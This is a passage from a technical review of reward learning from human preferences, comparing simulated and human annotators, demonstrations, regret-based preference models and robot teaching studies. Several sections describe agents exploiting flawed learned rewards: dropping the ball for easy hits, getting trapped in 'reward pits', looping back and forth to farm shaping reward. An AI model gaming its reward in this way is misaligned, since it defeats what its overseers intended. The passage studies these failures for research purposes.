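Researchers use simulated annotators mainly to save human labour. Ibarz and colleagues tested three ways of learning from comparisons on nine Atari games, with four amounts of feedback and three runs of each combination. The 324 training runs required just over a million comparisons, which would take one person about 1,400 hours at 750 an hour. A program answers them instantly. Using a program also makes failures easier to trace. If the agent does badly with a simulated annotator, either the reward model hasn't fitted the answers or the agent hasn't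 managed to maximise the learned reward. With a human annotator, the cause could also be mistaken answers or a different idea of good play.

### What the program hides

A simulated annotator needs a written reward, so these experiments test reward learning on tasks where it isn't necessary. The annotator also detects differences that people can't see. In Enduro, the player earns points continuously at a rate that depends on the car's speed. Two clips that look the same may differ by one point, and the annotator will prefer the one with the higher score. The standard rewards for simulated robots penalise large torques. Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because people can't judge torque from a video.

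The program also behaves exactly as the reward model assumes, adding up the reward earned during each clip and ignoring the situation the agent is in when the clip ends. If the program never makes a mistake, its choices show only the order of the clips, so the reward model can learn how much better one clip is than another only if the comparisons happen to include clips that fall between them. Ibarz and colleagues think this contributed to the agent's poor play in Seaquest, a submarine game in which bringing a full load of divers to the surface is worth much more than shooting enemies.

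Some newer experiments use a program that chooses between clips at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model. How often it prefers one clip to another depends on how much their rewards differ, but its mistakes follow the same pattern that is assumed when training the reward model. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, includes annotators that don't fit this assumption, such as one that sometimes gives the wrong answer at random and one that gives more weight to the end of a clip.

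### Robots and Atari games in 2017

Christiano and colleagues first tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks, including making the Hopper hop, making a four-legged robot walk and balancing a pendulum. A synthetic annotator answered 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons, and the researchers averaged five runs for each number of comparisons. They compared the results with those of agents trained on the true reward.

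With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched agents trained with the true reward on all eight tasks, although their training was less stable. With 1,400, they did slightly better than the agents trained with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this is because the reward model also gives positive rewards to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward, which gives the agent earlier hints about what to do.

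These tasks are easy for a reward model, though. The true rewards are simple formulas, with no term more complicated than a square or a product of two quantities, and the model receives those quantities directly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler way to learn the reward would have been enough for these tasks alone.

The seven Atari games were harder because the reward model had to work from images of the screen. The paper again lists 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic comparisons, but this is probably an error copied from the robot tasks, because the same passage discusses results with 3,300, the later Atari tests use 5,500, and Ibarz and colleagues quote the 2017 scores for 3,300 and 5,500.

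In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 comparisons were enough for the agent to match or come close to one trained on the true reward. In Seaquest and Q\*bert, it came close to that performance but learned more slowly. It never matched that performance in Space Invaders or Breakout, although it often cleared the first level of Space Invaders and scored 20 in Breakout, or 50 with enough comparisons.

In Enduro, the agent scored nothing with synthetic feedback. An agent that presses buttons at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so the annotator had no overtaking to reward. The same learning algorithm also had trouble learning from the true reward.

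A year later, Ibarz and colleagues repeated six of the games with comparisons alone but used deep Q-learning to train the agent. It scored higher in Enduro, at about 1,600, but lower in BeamRider (3,000 against 10,000 in 2017) and Q\*bert (5,800 against 13,000). The new agents had more comparisons (6,800 against 5,500), so a shortage of feedback cannot explain the lower scores. The reinforcement learning algorithm can evidently matter more than a moderate change in the number of comparisons, and a poor game score is not by itself evidence of a poor reward model.

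### Which parts of the method matter

Christiano and colleagues also ran ablations, removing or replacing one part of the system at a time. They used 700 synthetic comparisons for the robots and about 5,500 for Atari.

When single steps replaced clips on the robot tasks, the agent would have needed many more comparisons to reach the same results. A robot clip contains between 15 and 60 steps, and people compare two short clips nearly as quickly as two still images, so clips make much better use of an annotator's time. Longer clips provide more information per comparison but less per frame. Christiano and colleagues did not test single steps on Atari, where the reward model always looks at four consecutive frames.

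In another test, the program gave the exact total reward of each clip instead of comparing clips, and the reward model learned to predict that number. A number contains more information than a choice between two clips, but on the robot tasks comparisons worked much better. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the size of the rewards varies so much. When a model is trained to minimise squared error, the largest rewards have the most influence, and comparisons reduce this imbalance. For example, predicting 900 for a clip worth 1,000 gives a squared error of 10,000, while predicting 0 for a clip worth 1 gives a squared error of only 1.

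In the Atari games, where every reward had already been reduced to little more than its sign, neither scores nor comparisons were consistently better. Human annotators would probably have even more trouble with scores, because people give less consistent scores than comparisons.

The ablations also produced the mixed results for choosing questions by disagreement, although the discussion does not name the tasks on which random questions worked better. Simulations by Bıyık and colleagues show that the rule for choosing questions can matter a great deal. They compared two rules on four small tasks, with 100 randomly drawn reward functions for each task. Under the older rule, volume removal, the robot looks for questions to which every answer is equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical trajectories is optimal under this rule, because each answer has a probability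 of one half whatever the person wants, even though neither answer teaches the robot anything.

Their own rule maximises information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty the person would have when giving it. For two identical trajectories, both uncertainties are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. If half of the plausible reward functions clearly favour one trajectory and half clearly favour the other, the robot's uncertainty is 1 bit and the person's is close to zero, so the gain is almost 1 bit.

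The robot learned faster with information gain on all four tasks, and the simulated users made fewer mistakes because the questions were easier. An "about equal" option narrowed but did not close the gap. Like DemPref, information gain is practical only for rewards with a few weights.

### Nine Atari games with demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues dropped Space Invaders, for which they had no demonstrations, and added three games that are hard to explore: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. They compared four setups:

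- imitation, in which the agent only copies the demonstrations
- comparisons without demonstrations
- demonstrations and comparisons
- demonstrations and comparisons, plus the automatic labels that rank the expert's clips above the agent's first attempts.

The last three setups used 1,133, 1,700, 3,400 or 6,800 comparisons. Each run lasted 50 million steps. The table gives average scores with 6,800 comparisons, alongside the scores of the game tester who recorded the demonstrations and of an agent trained on both the demonstrations and the true reward. The fourth column includes the automatic labels.

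| Game | Game tester | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | not tabulated | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
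| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations were decisive in four games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress without them. In Hero, extra comparisons helped only when the agent also had demonstrations. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,133 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

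A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single round of the game, was enough to improve the agent's results significantly, and half worked about as well as the full set. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given score.

Enduro is the game where demonstrations clearly hurt performance. The tester averaged only 641 points, and the agent easily surpassed this in every setup. After that, the pressure to imitate the tester worked against the comparisons. More comparisons raised the score only when the agent had no demonstrations. In most of the remaining games, demonstrations made no significant difference. Scores in Breakout vary a lot between runs because they depend on whether the agent learns to send the ball behind the wall.

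#### Seven games or eight

The abstract states that the method beats imitation in seven games, but the results section reports a win in every game except Private Eye, which would be eight. The two counts appear to refer to different amounts of feedback. The discussion section links seven to about 1,000 comparisons, close to the smallest feedback schedule. The results section describes performance more generally and adds that the method beat imitation under every condition in six games.

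In Private Eye, the agent trained with comparisons did much worse than plain imitation unless it also had the automatic labels. Imitation is hard to beat in that game even with the true reward.

#### How good the agents were

Ibarz and colleagues describe their agents as superhuman in Pong and Enduro, meaning that they outscored the tester who recorded the demonstrations. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the tester averaged −8 and never won a recorded game. The agent's score of 19 is good, but a much lower score would also have beaten this tester. By the same standard, the agent's 85 points in Breakout would count as superhuman, since the tester averaged 38. In the other six games the agent scored lower than the tester, and in Montezuma's Revenge it scored less than a tenth as much.

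Training on the true reward is a better benchmark. Agents trained on the learned reward outscored those trained on the true reward in Pong and Private Eye. They reached between 60 and 80 per cent of the true-reward score in BeamRider, Enduro, Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert, about a third in Hero, just over a quarter in Breakout and 4 per cent in Seaquest.

The agent trained on the true reward could see it at every step, while the other agent's 6,800 comparisons covered at most 340,000 steps, less than 1 per cent of the first agent's experience. Ibarz and colleagues argue that a fair test would hide the true reward from the first agent 99 per cent of the time, and they expect that agent would then do very badly.

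The result in Seaquest has a more specific cause. The submarine has to surface for air, and the agent never learned to do this in any setup. The researchers had replaced the signal that a game was over with a small penalty, which the agent could more than make up for by staying underwater and shooting.

How well the reward model fit the preferences was a poor predictor of these scores. Each tie adds at least 0.693 to the loss, so a data set with many ties has a high minimum loss. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where ties are common, the loss came close to this minimum. In Enduro the loss was more than four times the minimum, yet the agent learned to play well because the model had learned to penalize crashes, even though it failed to separate clips that differed by a point or two.

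### How many comparisons a demonstration replaces

In Atari, a demonstration saves the agent from having to find the reward by chance. DemPref uses demonstrations only to learn about the reward, so its simulations measure a different benefit. Bıyık and colleagues tested it on a driving task, a lunar lander and a robot arm called Fetch. The robot had to learn three or four reward weights, and they measured how closely the direction of the estimated weights matched that of the true weights.

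On the driving task, one demonstration and ten comparisons gave the same accuracy as 30 comparisons alone. The equivalent number was 35 on the lander and 20 on the arm, so one demonstration replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons. These figures are approximate. Bıyık and colleagues repeated each test only eight times, and the runs they describe have 25 questions, too few to measure accuracy after 30 or 35. They chose the questions by volume removal, which is less efficient than information gain. In a later test with information gain, a demonstration still helped, mostly when the robot had asked few questions.

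Three demonstrations were better than one on the lander and, for the first few questions, on the driving task. Three were worse than one on the arm, though still better than none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to poor demonstrations, since it is harder to give good ones on the arm. But a planning program, not a person, produced these demonstrations by trying to maximise the true reward. Another possible cause is that DemPref's formula omits the term $Z(w)$, since any bias from the omission counts three times with three demonstrations.

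### Testing LEOPARD

LEOPARD learns from comparisons and from ranked good and bad demonstrations at the same time. Brown and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks, with 16 runs of each. They compared it with inverse reinforcement learning followed by comparisons, and with a method that combines comparisons with adversarial imitation. The synthetic annotator followed the Bradley-Terry model, and agents trained on the true reward supplied the demonstrations.

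LEOPARD scored highest on every task. On the Half-Cheetah, it scored 5,650, compared with 1,540 for the better alternative. On the Ant, a four-legged robot, the scores were 2,630 and 150. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, but the test favoured LEOPARD in some ways. Brown and colleagues set the amount of feedback by finding how much LEOPARD needed to do moderately well, and only LEOPARD could use the rankings of the demonstrations. They also helped the alternatives, though, by trying several training settings for each and reporting the best.

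Their comparison of different kinds of feedback is more relevant to whether combining them helps. The mixtures did not get extra feedback. For example, the test that combined comparisons and good demonstrations used half as many of each as the tests with only one kind of feedback.

| Feedback given to LEOPARD | Half-Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
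| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Brown and colleagues point out that comparisons with good demonstrations did consistently well. But good demonstrations alone did about as well. The combination scored 630 points higher on the Half-Cheetah, less than the standard error of the difference (about 680). Good demonstrations alone scored higher on Lunar Lander and the Ant. Adding bad demonstrations usually lowered the score.

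Cliff Walking is the exception, because good and bad demonstrations together gave the best result there. The paper's text says the full mixture was best, but its table contradicts this. The Cliff Walking averages also exclude runs in which the agent fell off the cliff extremely often, including 2 of the 16 runs that used comparisons and good demonstrations.

The demonstrations in this experiment came from well-trained agents, so the results probably make them look better than recordings by ordinary people would.

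### Four kinds of feedback

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) adds two more kinds of feedback, a rating from 1 to 5 and a stop signal that the simulated supervisor becomes more likely to give as the agent's mistakes build up. According to Baur and colleagues, Metz and colleagues had combined several kinds of feedback in 2025 by training separate reward models and merging them afterwards. Separately trained models can use different scales, which makes merging them difficult.

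MAVRL trains one reward model on all the feedback. For each step, a network predicts an average reward and an uncertainty. Each kind of feedback has its own formula for how probable it is under a given reward, and training maximises these probabilities together. The designer has to choose how noisy to assume each kind of feedback is, which affects how much it counts, but doesn't have to decide by hand how many comparisons a demonstration is worth.

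Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL on three small grid worlds and three standard control problems, averaging the results over ten runs. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and one trained on the true reward scores about 100.

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Both | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Grid with a rare reward | 80 | 95 | 90 | 100 |
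| Grid with a trap | 78 | 47 | 77 | 95 |
| Acrobot | 74 | 100 | 99 | 98 |
| CartPole | 92 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Lunar Lander | 48 | 116 | 76 | 94 |

All four kinds together gave high scores everywhere. On the grid with a cliff, averaging separately trained reward models in the style of Metz and colleagues scored 55, against 100 for MAVRL.

Comparisons and demonstrations without the other two kinds did less well. In five of the six tasks, the pair did no better than the more useful of the two alone, even though it had the full amount of both. On Lunar Lander, adding comparisons to 32 demonstrations reduced the score from 116 to 76. The pair may still be sensible for a designer who doesn't know in advance which kind will work. On the grid with a trap, for example, demonstrations alone scored 47 and the pair scored 77.

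These tests also leave out one of the main benefits of demonstrations in Atari. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent needed demonstrations to produce any reasonable behaviour. For the control problems, the clips came from a noisy version of the optimal policy, so the annotator had reasonable behaviour to compare from the start.

Using all four kinds of feedback helped partly because it provided more feedback in total. Baur and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fixed number of items, counting each demonstration, comparison, rating or stop signal as one item. On the grid with a trap, all four kinds together then scored 46, while comparisons alone scored 75. On the grid with a rare reward, the scores were 53 and 70. Combinations did better on the control problems, where all four kinds together scored 112 on Lunar Lander. Counting items this way is crude, since a demonstration takes much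 longer to give than a comparison.

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation for why the best kind of feedback depends on the budget. They measured how many reward functions remain possible after each kind of feedback, in a small grid world with a teacher who makes no mistakes. With five items of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions, because one demonstration implies that no other route from the same start is better. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, because they can rank any two routes, including two bad ones or two with different starting points.

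However, the comparisons have to be well chosen. In another grid world, which contained lava, two randomly selected routes rarely differed in whether they touched the lava, so most comparisons gave little information about how bad it was.

Unreliable demonstrations also did more damage than any other kind of unreliable feedback. In one test on the grid worlds, Baur and colleagues made one kind of feedback much less reliable than the reward model assumed and left the other three unchanged. On the grids with a cliff and a rare reward, MAVRL kept at least 90 per cent of its score when the comparisons, ratings or stop signals were faulty. When the demonstrations were faulty, the score fell to between 38 and 50 per cent, about as low as when all four kinds were faulty. The main experiment's allocation for these grids had a single demonstration alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop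 signals, so one faulty demonstration could outweigh several hundred reliable judgements.

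## Experiments with human annotators in simulated tasks

A synthetic annotator compares clips by score alone. A person can press the wrong key, misread a short clip or reward something the score doesn't count, but can also see that an agent is making progress before it scores any points. Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. both trained agents on human and synthetic answers in the same tasks, so the two can be compared.

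### What the annotators did

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who knew neither their algorithm nor the robot tasks, though an author gave the feedback for two of those tasks because time was short. The contractors had to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and judge only events they could see in it. For Atari, they first played the game for five minutes, because a short clip often doesn't show what a game is about. They were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so an agent got no credit for having more lives left. They were to treat a clip as bad if the agent died during it, and as average play if the agent was already dead at the start.

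The instructions also explained what to look for in each task. In BeamRider, shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad. For the Hopper, the first priority was moving a particular joint to the right, and the joint's height broke ties. These descriptions are close to the true rewards, so the experiments mainly test whether people can apply a stated rule to short clips. They show less about whether a reward model can learn preferences that nobody has put into words.

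Annotators took three to five seconds on average to answer each comparison, and a task took between 30 minutes and five hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game would take about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for one run took about a day and cost $25. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns. Their estimate assumes a fast annotator, though. At the 750 comparisons an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume, the same work would take 6.7 hours and cost about $48.

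### Human and synthetic answers in 2017

On the robot tasks, 700 human answers were usually only slightly less effective than synthetic ones, ranging from half as efficient to equally efficient depending on the task. On most Atari games, 5,500 human answers did about as well as the same number of synthetic answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer synthetic answers.

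Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. People make mistakes, and different contractors working on the same run may judge differently. Contractors also worked at uneven rates, so many answers could come from one short stretch of training and cover only a narrow range of behaviour. This last problem comes from how the work was organised, so better judgement would not solve it. Similarly, the Hopper's progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the schedule.

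Three tasks did not fit the general pattern:

- **Ant.** Human answers did significantly better than synthetic ones on this four-legged robot. The instructions made standing upright the first priority, ahead of speed, and this turned out to be a useful hint. The true reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less helpful. Whoever wrote the instructions therefore deserves at least part of the credit, and a program that followed the same rule might have done equally well.
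- **Enduro.** The agent had scored nothing with synthetic answers, but people tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, which gave it something to learn from. It outscored an agent that learned from the true reward with the same kind of algorithm.
- **Q\*bert.** The player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour. With human answers the agent never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to judge.

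Each task had only one run with human answers, while the synthetic results are averages of five runs for the robots and three for Atari. Results can vary a lot between runs, so a difference on a single task may be luck. The explanation for Enduro is the most convincing of the three, since it accounts for both the failure with synthetic answers and the success with human ones.

### Mistakes

Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning and told them to judge only what the clips showed. Their agents learned from demonstrations and either 3,400 or 6,800 comparisons. Human answers beat synthetic ones only in BeamRider, probably because people rewarded useful behaviour before it earned points. Human answers were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and about as good in most of the other games. The researchers again did only one human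 run for each game and amount of feedback.

One possible cause is random error. Ibarz and colleagues put the annotators' mistake rate at 5 to 10 per cent, which is at or above the 5 per cent that the reward model allows for. To test the effect of such mistakes, they made the synthetic annotator give wrong answers at various rates. Mistakes at the human rate had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, so few comparisons are informative and each wrong answer matters more. Random mistakes can therefore explain part of the failure there, but probably not the failures in Breakout and Pong.

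*S-EPOA* (2024) reports an experiment in which people compared clips of simulated robots. Their answers matched the true reward less often as the difference between the clips shrank, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Mistakes on near-ties harm the reward model less than the same number of mistakes on obvious pairs, because confusing two similar clips introduces little serious error. But *S-EPOA* warns that choosing "informative" questions can lead to more mistakes, because people may also be unable to separate the pairs that the reward model cannot.

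Some experiments probably underestimate how often ordinary annotators make mistakes. In *CLARIFY* (2025), for example, the annotators were the authors, who knew the tasks well.

Coarse judgement is not always a serious problem. In Q\*bert, people's answers did not reflect whether the agent had covered one tile or two during a clip, while synthetic answers did. But over 1,000 steps, the rewards learned from either kind of answer followed the game score well.

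### Teaching a different goal

In Breakout and Pong, the annotators prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. This is understandable, since a 1.7-second clip may well show a hit but no point. As a result, the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball and getting an easy hit when play restarted. For example, if a reward model gives 1 for a hit and subtracts 0.5 for a lost ball, the agent gains 0.5 each time it does this. The 2017 instructions for Breakout may have contributed to this kind of mistake, since they list hitting the ball before breaking the blocks.

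In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Suppose an attempt to get past an obstacle succeeds half the time, success is worth 1 and death is worth −2. The attempt is worth −0.5 on average, which is worse than the 0 from standing still. If death is worth 0, the same attempt is worth 0.5. The annotators sensibly judged dying to be bad play, but they had no way to tell the agent how bad it was compared with never leaving the room.

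An annotator's answer that contradicts the score can be a slip or a deliberate attempt to teach something, and Ibarz and colleagues do not explain how they told the two apart when counting mistakes. The difference matters because more comparisons help with random slips, which tend to cancel out, but if annotators consistently reward the wrong thing, more comparisons only make the reward model learn it more accurately.

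Ibarz and colleagues had thought people might do better than a program in games that are hard to explore, because they could encourage promising moves. The annotators did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. But this produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

Van Roy's example of an agent stuck at the top of a ladder suggests that the reward model caused the problem by rewarding a means to the goal as if it were the goal. Encouragement was less risky in Enduro because driving faster brings the agent up to the next car and then past it.

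Rewards for moving in the right direction can create a similar problem. If a step towards the exit earns 1 and a step back loses 0.5, an agent that walks back and forth gains 0.5 each round trip and never has to leave. Potential shaping would avoid this, but people don't usually balance their rewards so carefully. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people tried to teach simple learning programs to follow a path through a three-by-three grid. The programs often found loops that earned unlimited reward without completing the task.

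### Do people choose by summed reward?

A reward pit may also mean that the algorithm has misinterpreted a reasonable answer. An annotator who prefers a clip of the agent near the ladder may think the agent has made a good move, not that being there is valuable in itself. The usual Bradley-Terry model, which counts only the reward earned during each clip, cannot represent this difference.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible decisions. This is the clip's regret:

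$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \big].$$

Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the most reward the agent could expect from state $s_t$ onwards, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the most it could expect if it first took action $a_t$. Regret is zero for the best action and positive for every other action. The probability of preferring a clip follows the same logistic curve as before, but with the difference in regret instead of total reward.

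Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either. But after the first clip the agent can still finish with a total of −5, while after the second it is seven steps from the goal and its best possible total is −9. The clips' regrets are therefore 0 and 4, and the regret model predicts that people choose the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

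The two models also treat luck differently. If a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 100 with a probability of 1 in 1,000, a clip of someone winning has a total reward of 99, so the usual model predicts a strong preference for it over a clip of someone who buys no ticket. The regret model predicts the opposite preference, because it scores the decision to buy by its average loss of 0.9, even when the ticket wins.

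If people did choose by regret, their answers would be more informative in one respect. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of such answers is enough to determine which policies are best, even if the annotator never makes a mistake and runs vary in length. A clip has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, so the clips that nobody ranks below another reveal the optimal actions. Such answers would also settle whether each step in Mountain Car is worth −1 or +1, because changing the sign changes which actions are best.

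#### A test with 50 people

To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The participants learned to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Knox and colleagues excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

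The regret model predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for summed reward and 50 per cent for guessing, so neither model predicts individual answers well. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable because the participants could also answer "same". Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, a preference that summed reward cannot explain.

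Knox and colleagues then trained reward functions on subsets of the answers. The regret model led to a nearly optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model with about 18 to 90 answers, and both models always led to one with about 180 or more. However, the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than a random policy when those comparisons were left out.

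Using the regret model also takes more compute. The algorithm must compute the best achievable future reward under each reward function it considers, and in a large environment that means solving a new reinforcement learning problem every time the reward model changes. Knox and colleagues used an approximation and a reward that was a weighted sum of known features. The model also assumes that annotators can recognise the best action, which is doubtful when they are not good at the task.

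The usual method may still work if its assumption is wrong. If people choose by regret but the algorithm assumes they choose by summed reward, it learns the negative of each step's regret, known as the optimal advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies what happens when an agent trains on this number. The best action in each state earns 0 and every other action earns less, so maximising the total still leads to good behaviour. The agent's task is also easier, because it learns at every step whether it chose well. One danger is that comparisons of equal-length clips cannot determine a constant added to every step's reward, and this constant could again make it worthwhile for the agent never to finish.

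#### Evidence that regret is not the whole answer

In *STAIR*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) had people compare clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window. All the clips came from an expert policy, so hardly any contained bad decisions, and regret would predict almost no preference between them. People still preferred clips from later in the task. The wording of the question may have encouraged this, since people were asked which clip was more beneficial for achieving the objective.

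When people strongly prefer clips from later stages of a task, their answers mostly show how far the task has progressed, but the robot needs to learn how to move at each stage. In the worst case, the number of comparisons needed then grows with the square of the number of stages. Luan and colleagues therefore select pairs of clips from similar stages, using an estimate of how long the current policy takes to get from one state to another. With these pairs, the worst-case number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of stages.

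### Changing the annotator instead of the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to answer in the way the algorithm assumes, instead of looking for a model that fits people. They tried to change how participants translated their goals into choices, without changing the goals. All the participants had learned the true reward beforehand, but the reward-learning algorithm had no access to it.

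In the first experiment, the screen showed the total reward or the regret of each clip. Real annotators can't have this information, because calculating it requires the true reward, so the experiment mainly tested whether people could be influenced at all. In the other experiments, people either learned to calculate one of the two quantities or answered a reworded question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for total reward and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table shows whether the answers moved significantly towards the intended model, compared with a control group.

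| Change | People per group | Towards summed reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number on screen | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then the same task | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes | Not significantly |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new task tired people out. There was also less room for improvement, because in the new task untrained people already followed the regret model more closely than people trained to use summed reward followed the summed-reward model.

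These changes usually improved the learned rewards, but training people to use summed reward in the original task made the result worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the fact that several different rewards can fit answers based on summed reward, a weakness Knox and colleagues had identified. So even an annotator who follows the assumed model perfectly may not give the algorithm the information it needs.

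In a version of the grid with random tunnels, one question was meant to draw attention to both the rewards in the clip and the van's prospects at the end. It had no significant effect in the intended direction, but it moved people significantly towards regret. The effect of a new wording is evidently hard to predict, and with nine or ten people per group, the experiments could easily miss small effects.

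The 2017 instruction to judge only events visible in the clip was also meant to make people choose by summed reward. It cannot have fully worked, because Ibarz and colleagues' annotators received the same instruction and still rewarded promising directions. If they had followed it strictly, they might have created fewer reward pits, but those in Enduro might also have stopped rewarding the progress that made the agent succeed.

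### When people disagree

When there is no true reward to check answers against, two careful people can give opposite answers without either being wrong. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) asked 12 people to teach a robot arm how its surroundings should affect its behaviour, such as how much a stove's heat should matter when the arm moves near it. The participants taught it different preferences.

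Studies of language models have more data on disagreement because some of their datasets include several people's answers to the same question. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two such datasets in which people disagreed on more than 30 per cent of the items. Pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of these disagreements. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. The two groups often disagreed about individual pairs, although this may not show in a ranking of only a few models.

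Individual annotators are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for similar prompts and answers that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. Such gaps were common for the typical annotator, not just for a few careless ones. Some may be justified, since the prompts were not identical.

Neither Christiano and colleagues nor Ibarz and colleagues report having several people judge the same pair of clips, so their results cannot separate disagreement from error. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) suggests that disagreement can make crowd-sourced answers about simulated robots hard to learn from, because its algorithms assume a single annotator. If half the annotators want a robot to take the short route past a warm stove and half want it to go around, a single Bradley-Terry model fits their answers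 best by giving both routes the same reward, as it would if none of the annotators had a preference.

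## Studies of people teaching physical robots

Trial and error on a physical robot is slow because the robot has to move in real time, and it can be dangerous because the person teaching the robot is often within reach. It can also use up materials. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to peel fruit and vegetables in *How to Peel with a Knife*, and they list food waste among the drawbacks.

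The teacher's time is limited too. In studies where each participant teaches a robot from scratch, researchers typically ask for between 2 and 30 comparisons, compared with thousands for Atari games. Researchers manage with so few in two main ways. One is to describe the task with a handful of features chosen in advance, so that the robot only has to learn how much each one matters. The other is to start from a policy that can already do most of the task.

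### DemPref on a Fetch arm

DemPref takes the first approach, turning demonstrations into a prior over feature weights and then asking questions. Palan and colleagues tested it on a Fetch, a mobile robot whose arm has seven joints, with 15 people, six of whom had worked with robots before. The participants had to teach the arm to get its gripper as close as possible to a goal while avoiding a block and staying low over the table.

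Each participant taught the robot once with inverse reinforcement learning and once with DemPref, in varying order. They gave five demonstrations for inverse reinforcement learning, steering the gripper from a keyboard. For DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons. The robot then trained in simulation on each learned reward and performed three runs on the real arm, with the objects laid out differently than during teaching.

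Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better, and they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.0201 for both). They did not find it significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), although many had struggled with the keyboard. One wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot". DemPref also made participants wait about 45 seconds while the computer generated each question. With fifteen questions, they spent about 11 minutes of the roughly half-hour process waiting.

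The robot trained by inverse reinforcement learning often didn't try to reach the goal. Palan and colleagues found that its learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the block. Suppose reaching the goal adds 10 to the reward, and passing the block subtracts the block's closeness multiplied by a weight. In the teaching layout the closeness is 1, so reaching the goal is worth 9 with the correct weight of 1 and 7 with a mistaken weight of 3. The robot reaches for the goal in both cases, which hides the mistake. In one of the test layouts the block was nearer to the robot. If the closeness there is 4, reaching the goal is worth 6 with the correct weight but −2 with the mistaken one, so the robot with the mistaken weight stays where it is.

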